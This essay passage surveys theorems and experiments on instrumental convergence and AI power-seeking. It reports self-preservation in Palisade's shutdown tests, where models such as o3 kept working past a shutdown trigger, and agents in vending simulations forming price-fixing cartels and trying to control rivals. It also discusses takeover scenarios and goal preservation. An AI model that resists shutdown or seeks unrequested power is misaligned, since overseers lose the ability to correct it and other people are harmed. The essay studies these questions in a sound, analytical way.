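Unequal resources can reverse the result. In November 2020, the program Komodo beat the top grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura despite starting two pawns down. But titotal's *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* describes how an amateur beat Stockfish when Stockfish started without its queen. By the usual values of the pieces, the amateur had 39 points of material and Stockfish had 30. Exchanging all their knights and bishops would leave the amateur with 27 and Stockfish with 18, which raises the amateur's advantage from 30 to 50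 percent and gives Stockfish fewer pieces to set traps with. In a conflict with an AI, people might start with nearly all the factories, weapons and power stations, but nobody knows whether that advantage would be too small, like Nakamura's two pawns, or large enough, like the amateur's extra queen.

A real conflict also lacks fixed rules. Yudkowsky and Soares think this favours the more intelligent side, which might use technology that its opponents did not know was possible. They compare humanity to the Aztecs facing guns. The Spaniards also had many thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec population, so better weapons were only part of why they won. The Aztecs could not have foreseen the smallpox either, and the Spaniards benefited from it without planning it.

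A chess player can also lose one game and play another. If there are no draws, a player rated 200 points above their opponent loses about a quarter of single games but is almost certain to win a hundred-game match. An AI that could fight humanity only once would need a much larger advantage to be equally confident of winning, and it would have no earlier fights from which to estimate that advantage.

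## Theorems about power and resources under randomness

An extra queen helps with almost any plan in chess, so a player can want one before settling on a plan. Omohundro and Bostrom similarly expected resources and survival to help with nearly any final goal. Economists, computer scientists and philosophers have proved theorems that bear on this claim. Some of these theorems still largely hold when chance partly determines an action's outcome, while others require an agent that can reliably get the outcome it picks.

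### The turnpike

In 1958, the economists Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow asked how a planner should build up an economy to have as much as possible of a chosen good at a distant date. They compared the answer to a long car journey, in which drivers bound for different towns take the same turnpike (toll motorway) and leave it at different exits.

Suppose an island produces only grain and tools. From g units of grain and t units of tools, the islanders can make 2.2√(gt) units of new goods in a year, in any mix, which uses up the old stock. They start with one unit of each. One planner wants as much grain as possible after twenty years, and another wants as many tools as possible. Both should make equal amounts of grain and tools for nineteen years, because production then grows by 10 percent a year, faster than with any other mix. In the last year, one makes only grain and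 the other only tools, and each ends up with 13.5 units. If the planner who wanted grain had devoted three-quarters of production to it for the first nineteen years, and then made only grain, she would have ended up with 0.9 units.

In 1961, Roy Radner proved a more general version. The best path is far from the fastest-growing mix for at most a fixed number of years, however long the plan. Those years come mostly at the beginning, when the planner corrects the initial stock, and at the end, when she turns the stock into what she wants.

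Good and bad harvests need not change this. If the weather multiplies each year's production by a random factor that is the same for every mix of grain and tools, the planners' final stock varies but their best plan stays the same. If grain is riskier than tools, however, a planner who especially wants to avoid a very small final stock may choose a different mix from one who cares only about the average final stock.

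The theorem also assumes that the planner always prefers to have more at the end. A planner who wants one unit of grain twenty years from now, and has no use for more, doesn't need to follow the turnpike.

### Power as average attainable value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, mention turnpike theory as a forerunner. They wanted a result for goals of any kind, including those unrelated to accumulating goods. They use a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities that each action leads to other states. A goal is a reward function, which assigns a number to every state. With a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one now.

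They define the power of a state s as an average, over many reward functions, of the best value that an agent could achieve from there:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

Here V*(s) is the total discounted reward from the best possible behaviour. Subtracting R(s), the reward for already being in the state, leaves only the reward the agent can still influence. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step, so an agent that could get a reward of 1 forever would have a power of 1.

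Suppose an agent can go either to outcome A or to a junction where it can choose outcome B, C or D. It stays forever in whichever outcome it reaches. Each outcome's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. At A, the agent gets 0.5 on average. At the junction, it gets the best of three draws. The largest of n draws averages n/(n + 1), because the chance that all n fall below x is xⁿ. The junction therefore has a power of 0.75, compared with 0.5 for A.

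These numbers depend on how we draw the rewards, so Turner and colleagues count rearrangements instead. Any four different rewards can be assigned to A, B, C and D in 24 ways. A gets the highest reward in six of them, and in the other 18 the agent does best by going to the junction. Whenever a reward function favours A, swapping the rewards of A and B gives one that favours the junction.

Their main theorem extends this argument to an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run. It applies to two separate sets of long-run outcomes that have a symmetry, meaning that some way of swapping states in pairs turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. Then, for every reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards among the states favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. If the larger set has an extra outcome that is best for some goal, then for at least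 some reward functions, strictly more rearrangements favour the larger set.

Shutdown resembles A because it is usually a single state that the agent can never leave. In Pac-Man, a player about to walk into a ghost can end up in one "game over" state or, by turning round, in thousands of other states. If the agent could stay in any of a thousand other states, and all the rewards differ, "game over" is best in only one of every 1,001 rearrangements of the rewards. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could.

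Power in this sense doesn't always predict behaviour. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, the agent can take a road to all three possible outcomes or a more direct road to two of them. The road to all three gives more power, 0.75 against 0.67, but the direct road is better for two-thirds of randomly drawn goals. The theorem also describes perfect behaviour in a fully visible world with finitely many states, while real AI systems learn imperfect behaviour. Designers also don't choose rewards by shuffling them. Turner and colleagues accept this, but think it may be hard to specify a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

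### Adding chance to the fork

Suppose that the agent at the junction doesn't always get what it chooses. With probability ε, chance overrides the choice and picks B, C or D at random. A random pick is worth 0.5 on average, so the junction is now worth

0.75(1 − ε) + 0.5ε = 0.5 + 0.25(1 − ε).

Its advantage over A is 0.25(1 − ε). If keeping the options open has a cost of 0.1, such as a toll on the road to the junction, it is better than A on average only when ε is below 0.6.

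| Chance of an override, ε | Average value of the junction | Advantage over A | Advantage after paying 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.10 |

Options have value only to the extent that the agent can choose among them. Adding more options helps less than one might expect. With a thousand outcomes at the junction instead of three, the best is worth 0.999 on average, but giving up 0.1 is still not worthwhile once ε exceeds 0.8.

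Ignorance has the same effect as an override. Turner and colleagues point out that some sequence of choices would lead you to buy the winning lottery ticket, yet nobody would say you have the power to win the lottery. In their example with five possible outcomes, an agent that knows nothing about its surroundings acts at random and gets 0.5 on average. An agent that knows how to reach three outcomes gets 0.75, and one that knows how to reach all five gets 0.83.

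Chance can also break the symmetry that the main theorem needs. A guaranteed outcome such as A has no copy at a junction where every choice is partly a lottery. Suppose the four rewards are 1, 0.99, 0.98 and 0. Without chance, the junction is the better choice in 18 of the 24 arrangements. If chance overrides one choice in ten, A is better in 18 of the 24, because getting any of the three good rewards for certain is better than risking the 0. The junction still has a higher average reward, 0.97 compared with 0.74, because when the 0 is at A, choosing the junction nearly always avoids it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness makes their condition hard to satisfy.

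Chance is much less harmful if it acts before the agent chooses. Suppose a storm blocks each road out of a village with probability one half, independently of the others. A traveller with one road gets out half the time, while a traveller with three gets out seven times in eight, provided she can see which roads are open. The extra roads are useful here because of the randomness. If the storm instead struck after she had set out and blew her onto one of the roads at random, the extra roads would be useless.

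The probability ε measures how often chance changes which outcome the agent gets, not how chaotic the world is. Someone choosing between three towns to live in can't predict the weather in any of them, but she still gets the town she chose. If a goal is coarse, meaning that it depends only on an aggregate, ε can stay close to zero even when the details are thoroughly chaotic.

### Gallow's random desires

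In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow is more sceptical. He distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he won't try to become one, because he values his time more than the money. An argument that superintelligent AI is dangerous needs a claim about what an agent will pursue, which depends on what the agent would have to give up and risk as well as what it would gain.

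Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent named Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He lists the ways the world might turn out and gives each "world" a random number for how much Sia wants it. The numbers are independent of each other and have the same expected value, and each is as likely to be above that value as below it. Sia chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by the probability that the action leads to each world.

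In Gallow's main version, each action leads to different worlds, so Sia can also care about how she reaches an outcome. For example, if she wants to calculate the digits of π, she may dislike interrupting the work to gather resources. In this version, when she makes a one-off choice between two actions, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one makes her rich.

With three or more actions, a bias appears. If the numbers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected utility of an action has a spread of

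σ × √(p₁² + p₂² + … + p_N²),

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the worlds it could lead to. This is the formula that Gabaix used for large firms and GDP. An action that leads to one world for certain has the full spread σ, but one that leads to any of 100 equally likely worlds has a spread of only σ/10. An action with a wider spread is more likely to come out best, and also more likely to come out worst. Sia is therefore biased towards actions that leave less to chance.

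The bias is modest. In Gallow's three-action example, the actions have about a 38, 33 and 29 percent chance of being chosen. He proves that, in a one-off decision between n actions, each has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being best, which is 25 percent for three actions and 12.5 percent for four. Gallow stresses that "more likely" need not mean "likely". Someone asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

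One-off decisions leave out a major reason for gathering resources, which is to be in a better position later, so Gallow also considers sequences of decisions. In one sequence, Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow. If there are ten prizes and she wants each to a random degree, there is a 90 percent chance that she prefers one of the later nine and so waits. This bias towards choices that leave more options later agrees with Turner and colleagues' result at the fork.

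He also finds a bias towards Sia keeping her desires. Suppose she will eventually choose between a and b, and that changing her desires would make her choose a. Keeping her desires gives her the better of two worlds by her present standards, while changing them gives her a third world. If the values of all three worlds come from the same distribution, she prefers to keep her desires two times out of three.

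### When the biases conflict

A plan that keeps more choices open can also leave more to chance. Gallow's example is repeated Russian roulette. At each stage, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play with a one-in-six risk of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Most of her possible plans involve playing at least once. Each of these is less likely to be chosen than the safe option because it leaves more to chance, but there are so many that, with random desires, she is more likely to play than to take the safe option immediately. Her preference for having more choices therefore differs from a preference for survival.

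Gallow thinks several of the aims on Bostrom's list could leave more to chance. For example, an agent that improves its own mind can't easily predict what it will then decide, and a plan to eliminate humanity depends on how people respond, which may be hard to predict. He concludes that the biases he found do not show that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence.

The most questionable assumption in his model is that we can learn nothing about how much Sia wants one world from how much she wants another. Most goals we can describe assign similar values to similar worlds. An agent that wants paperclips will value a world with a million of them about as much as a world with a million and one, whether or not it rained during production.

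Correlation between desires matters a great deal in a chaotic world. Suppose Sia has three actions. Two have certain results, but chaos means the third could lead to any of 10,000 equally likely worlds. If her desires for those worlds are independent, the chaotic action has a spread of only σ/100 and is best about 25 percent of the time. Now suppose the worlds differ only in details she hardly cares about, and her desires for them have a correlation of 0.9. The formula for correlated parts then gives a spread of 0.95σ, and the action is best 33 percent of the time, so the bias against chance almost disappears.

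Gallow's bias against leaving things to chance is therefore weak for agents with coarse goals, as long as chaos affects only the details. This does not restore Bostrom's whole list, because we still need to know which aggregates the agent cares about and whether resources help it change them.

### When power is predictable

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original claim under weaker assumptions. He treats all outcomes alike and allows any pattern of desires except complete indifference, but does not assume that desires for different outcomes are independent.

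For Tarsney, power is the range of lotteries that an agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. He proves that if one situation offers every lottery available in another and some extra ones, a random agent is more likely than not to prefer the first. If the first situation also lets the agent improve on every lottery in the second, whatever the agent wants, practically every agent prefers the first.

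The fork with chance fits this definition well. The possible lotteries over the three outcomes B, C and D form a triangle, and each corner is a lottery that guarantees one outcome. An agent whose choices always take effect can reach every point in the triangle by choosing at random with suitable probabilities. As ε rises, the reachable region shrinks towards the centre. At ε = 1 only the centre is left, where all three outcomes are still possible but the agent has no power over which one it gets.

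Lowering ε enlarges this triangle in every direction, so every agent that cares which outcome it gets would want to lower it. This makes control over chance itself a convergent instrumental goal, though it may not be worth much. Lowering ε from 0.4 to 0.2 raises the junction's average value by only 0.05, so many agents would not give up 0.1 in value for it.

Agents may also accept risk to gain power. Suppose an agent's present position is worth 0.5 to it, a more powerful position is worth 0.75, and a failed attempt to reach it leaves the agent with nothing. The attempt is worthwhile if the chance of failure is below one third.

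Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations in a way that predicts what random agents will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 25 percent and leave the others at 8.3 percent each. An agent that wants to avoid one disaster and is happy with any other outcome prefers the first situation, because it can avoid the disaster for certain rather than with a probability of 92 percent. An agent that wants one particular outcome prefers the second, because it can get that outcome with a probability of 25 percent rather than 11 percent. Unless we know which kind of agent is more common, we can't say which situation offers more power in any sense that predicts behaviour.

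This problem disappears near absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent could do better by its own standards than to have absolute power. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, unless the agent is already doing well by those standards or would have to give up a great deal to seek it.

The more options an agent already has, the less risk it should take to gain others. Suppose success lets it choose among a thousand outcomes with rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the best of which is worth 0.999 on average, while failure leaves it with a random outcome, worth 0.5 on average. An agent with average prospects that can now choose among three outcomes should accept up to about a 50 percent risk of failure. With nine outcomes, the limit is about 20 percent, and with 99 it is less than 2 percent.

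Tarsney expects his results to predict much less in a world of many competing agents, where even the most powerful can't hope for near-absolute power and seeking it is very risky. Chaos also makes absolute power impossible if outcomes include every detail, such as the weather on a given afternoon next year. But an agent whose goal depends only on an aggregate needs reliable control of only that aggregate, so chaos in the details does not rule out something close to absolute power for its purposes.

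Tarsney and Gallow disagree less about the mathematics than about how worried we should be. Gallow warns that a choice can still be unlikely when there is a bias towards it, while Tarsney thinks that even a 50 percent chance of a power-seeking superintelligence would be alarming. Neither shows that real AI systems will have random desires. Tarsney also notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's, as when several friends order a pizza and each would happily accept anyone else's suggestion. But one agent's power usually does reduce another's when they want different things and won't give way.

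### Enough resources or as many as possible

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin asks what it means for resources to "promote" a goal. A natural answer is that they make success more likely, but he argues that we must also specify the alternative we are comparing them with. Opening an umbrella promotes staying dry compared with standing in the rain without one, but not compared with standing under a roof.

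Sharadin accepts that having extreme resources rather than none would help with almost any goal, but he does not find this frightening, because an agent will rarely face only those two choices. We could even rule out having none by guaranteeing every agent a basic income. It would be dangerous for an agent to have a reason to take extreme resources rather than moderate ones, but he denies that nearly all goals provide such a reason. For example, if he wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now, a million dollars makes him no more likely to succeed than one dollar does.

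Randomness partly answers Sharadin's argument. An agent that wants to buy gum every day for fifty years needs a reserve against illness, theft and rising prices, even though each stick costs very little. But the benefit of adding to the reserve shrinks quickly as the reserve grows. The casino that took only unit bets was almost safe from ruin with 100 units, so more money would hardly have helped. Uncertainty therefore gives many agents a reason to gather more than the bare minimum, but seldom a strong reason to gather everything.

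Goals without an upper limit are different. Like the islanders who wanted as much grain as possible, an agent that wants as many digits of π as possible can always use more resources, such as another computer. Sharadin replies that we have no reason to expect most of a superintelligence's goals to have no upper limit, and that Bostrom's argument is supposed to work without assuming what the goals are. This is a fair criticism of a universal claim, but it is less reassuring about a particular AI system if its designers train it to maximise something, such as profit.

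### A dispute about timing

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler reject the claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals. They argue that abandoning a goal is not itself a failure to take the means that the goal requires. Suppose an agent counts grains of sand until noon and then stops wanting to. Before noon it did what its goal required, and after noon it no longer had the goal. If it had no good reason to change, its mistake was about which ends to have, but the convergence claim concerns only means.

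However, the agent may be able to compare the two futures before noon. If it can press a button that removes its goal, then by its standards at that moment, pressing the button leads to fewer counted grains. Gallow's result about keeping desires relies on this comparison. An agent that chooses by expected utility will not press the button unless it gains something else it wants.

One commenter in an online discussion of *A Timing Problem* suspected the dispute was only about words. He said the agents to fear are those that care about something the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder. Gandhi would presumably have refused a pill that made him want to kill, because he cared about the people he might have killed, not just about acting on whatever goals he had.

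The timing argument is stronger when the agent does not choose the change in its goal. If an accident or unforeseen retraining changes its goal, the agent may never act against a goal it has at the time. An agent that foresees such a change has the same reason to prevent it as to leave the button alone, though preventing a chance event may not be worth the effort.

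## AI agents in tests of earning money and accepting shutdown

Gallow and Tarsney proved their theorems about imaginary agents with random desires. Researchers have also tested real AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools such as email and a notebook, so that they can act for long periods without help. Some tests measure how well the agents earn money, and others test whether they let people switch them off.

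### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench*, by the founders of the AI-testing company Andon Labs (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), gave nine language models a simulated vending machine to run. Each agent started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It had to find wholesalers, order goods by email, set prices and tell a helper program to fill the machine. Simulated customers bought less when prices rose, and their purchases also varied with the weekday, season, weather and chance.

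The score was the agent's net worth at the end, which is its cash, the money still in the machine and the wholesale value of unsold goods. This is a coarse goal, since any mix of sales that produces the same total is equally good. Each model had five runs:

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| One person, one run | $844 | – |
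| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

The averages hide large differences between runs of the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average by far, but it increased its net worth in only three of its five runs. Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged $572 because of one good run, and its other four failed within days.

Most failures started when the agent tried to restock on the morning of the delivery date given in a supplier's email, before the goods had arrived. It could have waited a few hours, but it took unrelated actions instead and rarely recovered. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business, found that the $2 fee was still being charged, and tried to report the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime.

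Backlund and Petersson doubt that full memory explains these breakdowns, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically stopped selling 51 days after its memory filled up. Unpredictable customers do not explain them either. A person could have recovered from every one of these mistakes.

### Higher scores since 2025

A harder version added dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. It lasts a simulated year, and the score is the final money balance, averaged over five runs. According to Futurism, Gemini 3 Pro finished with just under $5,500 and Claude Opus 4.6 with just over $8,000, again starting from $500. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 later set a new record. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, and notes that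 even the top models earn only a small fraction of that.

The rise was not steady. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Opus 4.8 as a step back in performance. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 also scored below the older Opus 4.7, however much reasoning the testers allowed it.

In a competitive version, several agents run machines at the same location, and some have tried to control their rivals. Fable 5 planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to forming cartels, a gap that large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 started wholesaling without being told to and offered rivals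 bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

All these agents had instructions to make money, so the tests measure how well they gather resources, not whether they would seek resources for some other purpose. The attempts to control rivals are closer to what Omohundro and Bostrom described, because the agents tried to gain that control as a means to profit without being asked to.

### Twenty machines and a simple program

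*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, October 2026) describes a larger test, in which an agent starts with 40,000 yuan and runs 20 machines from a shared warehouse for 180 simulated days. The researchers based customer demand on six months of sales records from real machines. They ran each of five models three times in the same simulated world and compared them with a simple rule-based program. The program sets stock targets from the last 30 days of sales, restocks once a week and makes small trial changes to prices. The program's row in the table shows results from three simulated worlds with different random demand.

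| Agent | Average net assets (thousand yuan) | Standard deviation | As a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309.4 | 34.1 | 11% |
| Simple program | 208.7 | 2.3 | 1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148.4 | 16.7 | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133.9 | 27.2 | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103.0 | 11.3 | 11% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.5 | 41.8 | 46% |

The program cannot predict any individual purchase, but its final wealth varies little, by about as much as averaging would give. In the simulation, random shocks typically change a machine's daily demand by about 60 percent. Because demand is correlated from one day to the next, the 3,600 machine-days are equivalent to about 2,350 independent ones. If all the machines were equally busy, total demand would therefore vary by 60 percent divided by √2,350, or about 1.2 percent.

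The models' results vary at least ten times as much, so most of that variation must come from their own decisions. Three runs are too few to measure the variation well. If the results follow a bell curve, an observed spread of 11 percent is compatible with a true spread from about 6 to 69 percent.

All 15 runs ended with more money than they started with, whereas every model in the 2025 test had runs that went off course. Newer models are probably more reliable, but the two tests differ too much to show by how much. For example, agents in AutoVend order, stock and set prices through dedicated tools, so they have no emails to misread.

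Only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the simple program, and it did so in all three runs. The cost of running a model would also matter to an agent that had to pay for its own computing. GPT-6.1 Sol gained about 1,100 yuan per dollar spent on computing, compared with about 31,000 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which earned much less in total.

### Shops with real customers

Real customers can look for an agent's weaknesses, unlike simulated ones, which follow a formula. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The model found suppliers for unusual requests and refused to sell harmful items, but the shop lost money.

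Employees talked it into discount codes and free goods. It offered Anthropic staff 25 percent off, although nearly all its customers were Anthropic staff. When someone pointed this out, it announced that it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that costs $15 online.

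These losses did not average out, because every customer who asked for a discount pushed the shop's profit down. Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree. It also warns that many agents based on similar models could go wrong for similar reasons. A thousand shops run by one model might then behave like far fewer than a thousand independent shops.

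The project's second phase did better. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that a newer model, new instructions, more tools and new roles all came at once, so nobody can tell which of them helped. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven real machines run by AI agents, and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) reports that AI-run stores and cafes followed within a year. This growth shows that people are willing to try such businesses, which may or may not be profitable.

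### Tests of accepting shutdown

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, tested in 2025 whether models would let people shut them down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a design in which a model worked through a series of questions and learned partway through that requesting the next one would trigger its shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and his colleagues at Palisade counted the model as resisting if it still answered later questions.

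How often models resisted shutdown depended heavily on their instructions. In Palisade's first tests, OpenAI's o3 resisted in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow shutdown, and in 7 of 100 with one. Palisade later tested 13 models with many different wordings, and the highest rate of resistance was 97 percent. Models resisted more often when the wording suggested that their own survival was at stake. To the researchers' surprise, models were also less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the developer's standing instructions than when it was in the user's message.

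Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the instructions conflicted, because the models were told both to finish the questions and to allow a shutdown that would stop them from finishing. When the two researchers stated clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority, none of the models they tested resisted. Palisade answered that clearer instructions reduced resistance in its own later tests but did not eliminate it in every model, so confusion about the instructions could not be the whole explanation.

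The DeepMind reply weakens the idea that these models value their own survival. But Bostrom argues that an agent will avoid shutdown to finish its task, even if it doesn't value its own survival. More importantly, the models gave up the task once they knew which instruction took priority. An agent that cared above all about finishing would have resisted anyway.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* separates three claims: that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, that some future systems will, and that future systems will do so when resistance would lead to an existential catastrophe. Palisade's tests support the first claim but are weak evidence for the third, because continuing a quiz doesn't show what a model would do if the stakes were high and the instructions clear. The paper adds that most of the results for 12 of the 13 models could count as evidence against widespread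 resistance.

Even a low rate of resistance could matter if many copies of a model were running. If o3 resisted shutdown in 7 percent of 10,000 independent runs, there would be about 700 cases, give or take 25, though nobody could predict which runs they would be. But a hundred test runs only narrow the rate to between about 3 and 14 percent, so the real number could be from 300 to 1,400. Different instructions could shift it much further. To measure such a shift, researchers compare averages over many runs, as climate scientists do to find a forced response.

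### Consistent and random errors

Whether a model's mistakes add up depends on whether they tend in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by giving models the same task at least 30 times. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

The bias is the error in the model's average answer, and the variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose a shop should order 100 cans each week, but its agent orders 110 on average, with a standard deviation of 20. The squared bias is 100 and the variance is 400, so variance makes up 80 percent of the mean squared error. Hägele and colleagues call this share "error-incoherence".

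They tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The random share was larger on tasks where models reasoned longer or took more actions. Longer attempts at the same science question or programming task also had a larger random share than shorter ones, so task difficulty alone doesn't explain the difference.

Hägele and colleagues compared models of different sizes from the Qwen3 family. Larger models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, their remaining errors were less random than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as random or more random, although this trend was noisy.

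From these results, Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a wrong goal. But a small bias can matter more than a large variance if an agent repeats a task many times. After N independent decisions, the bias has added up to N times its size, while the random part has grown only by a factor of √N. The random share of the total squared error is then

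variance/(N × bias² + variance).

After 100 weeks, the agent in the example has ordered 1,000 cans too many, give or take 200. The random share has fallen from 80 percent to 4 percent.

This calculation assumes that one mistake doesn't lead to another, but within a single long task it often does, as when a misread delivery date led to a message to the FBI. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Variance made up a larger share of the error as the number of steps rose, and increasing model size reduced bias faster than variance. Averaging several answers to one question reduces variance without changing bias, but an agent usually can't undo its actions in the world and try again.

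AutoVend allows a rough test of which effect is stronger in a business. Four models fell short of the simple program's result, and they did so mostly consistently. Random variation accounts for only about 1 to 11 percent of their squared shortfall. Some mistakes were repetitive. In one run, Kimi K3 placed the same order for 21 products six times, although some of those products were not selling.

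A consistent error does not necessarily indicate a hidden goal. Kimi K3's warehouse full of unsold goods, for example, was presumably not its goal. Hägele and colleagues used tasks with known right answers, so their results provide little evidence about what models would pursue if left to themselves. They also warn that if designers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could become the main source of error as models improve and their other errors shrink.

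### Five goals compared

These experiments allow each of the common convergent goals to be judged separately. The table gives answers to three questions about each goal, along with the basis for those answers.

| Goal | Is the target an aggregate? | Does progress add up? | Does it need detailed foresight? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Yes | Yes | Little | Simulations and a few real shops |
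| Survival | Only for a group of copies | Not for a single copy | Some, to notice threats | Mostly argument |
| Self-improvement | Largely | Yes, if the agent can test each change | Some | Mostly argument |
| Keeping one's goals | No | No, since one bad change can undo it | A lot, if the agent keeps changing | Argument |
| Predictable surroundings | Partly | Often | Little | Argument |

The evidence is strongest for gathering resources. AutoVend's simple program multiplied its money by five using only recent averages, so an agent can gather resources without foreseeing individual events. But the agent needs a reserve, as the gambler's-ruin formula suggests. When Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini a starting balance of $100 instead of $500, it sold far fewer goods. The evidence is weaker where people react to the agent, since the office shop lost money to customers who learned how to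 bargain with it. Whether an agent with an unrelated task would gather money unasked is still debated.

### Survival and copies

If a single copy of an AI system has a 1 percent chance of shutdown each month, it has only a 30 percent chance of lasting ten years. Having survived so far does not lower its risk of shutdown the next month.

Running more copies improves the odds that at least one survives if the copies face separate dangers. If each of 100 copies has a 30 percent chance of lasting ten years, the probability that all of them are gone by then is less than one in a thousand trillion. But if a company can withdraw every copy with one decision, and has a 1 percent chance of doing so each month, the group is no safer than a single copy. A group's survival therefore depends less on its size than on how many people or companies would have to act to end it.

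These are arguments from probability. Palisade tested whether models would try to avoid shutdown, but not whether they could survive for long against people trying to stop them. The tests also required no foresight, because the models learned in advance exactly when the shutdown would come.

### Self-improvement and keeping one's goals

An agent's ability can be treated as an average over many tasks, and small improvements can add up. An agent that can test changes and undo them doesn't need to predict which ones will work, just as a website owner running an A/B test doesn't. This approach is less reliable for abilities the agent can't easily test, such as judgement in a kind of crisis that has never happened.

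So far, agents in these business tests have not improved much through experience. In AutoVend, net assets grew more slowly near the end than near the beginning in 13 of the 15 runs, though Shi and colleagues caution that changing conditions could explain some of the slowdown. GLM-5.3-Flash made four impossible requests for stock, corrected them, and made the same four requests again five days later. The higher scores on the vending tests came from companies training new models, not from agents improving themselves while running a shop.

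Keeping a goal unchanged is different, because a goal is not a quantity that an agent can have more or less of. A system that never changes can keep its goals by copying its files exactly, which error-correcting codes make easy. Keeping them is harder if the system also tries to improve itself. If each of 50 changes independently has a 98 percent chance of leaving the goal intact, the chance that all 50 do is only 36 percent. To do better, the agent would have to know how each change will affect its decisions in situations it has not yet met, and such details are the hardest to predict. Self-improvement may therefore conflict with keeping its goals.

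An agent's behaviour can change even when its files stay the same. On 31 March 2025, the agent in Anthropic's shop began to claim that it was a person, and the next morning it promised to deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It later returned to normal. Nobody retrained it during this time, and Anthropic does not fully understand either change. The agent was probably confused rather than pursuing a new goal, but an agent that wanted to protect its goals would have to guard against such episodes as well as retraining.

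### Making the world easier to predict

On the AI Impacts website, Heninger and Johnson suggest that reducing chaos is another convergent goal. They argue that any intelligent being that designs or plans something has a reason to do this, because planning is easier in a predictable world. They see a similar pattern in the work of the political scientist James C. Scott, who observed that planned forests, farms and cities tend to be simpler than those that grow without a plan.

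Pursuing this goal takes little foresight. A wall, for example, keeps out the wind without anyone forecasting the weather. Separate measures can also add up, as when a shop signs a fixed-price contract with one supplier this month and with another next month, and each contract makes its costs steadier. In the earlier junction example, every agent that cared about the outcome gained from reducing the role of chance, though often only slightly.

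An agent with a coarse goal has less reason to reduce chaos than Heninger and Johnson's argument suggests. AutoVend's simple program would gain almost nothing from knowing who will buy which drink, because random demand changes its final wealth by only about 1 percent. An agent like this would benefit mainly from controlling the few things that can substantially change its total, such as a large supplier or a competitor's prices. Heninger and Johnson note that people sometimes want chaos, for example to mix fluids or roll dice, and they are unsure how much their suggestion should affect anyone's decisions.

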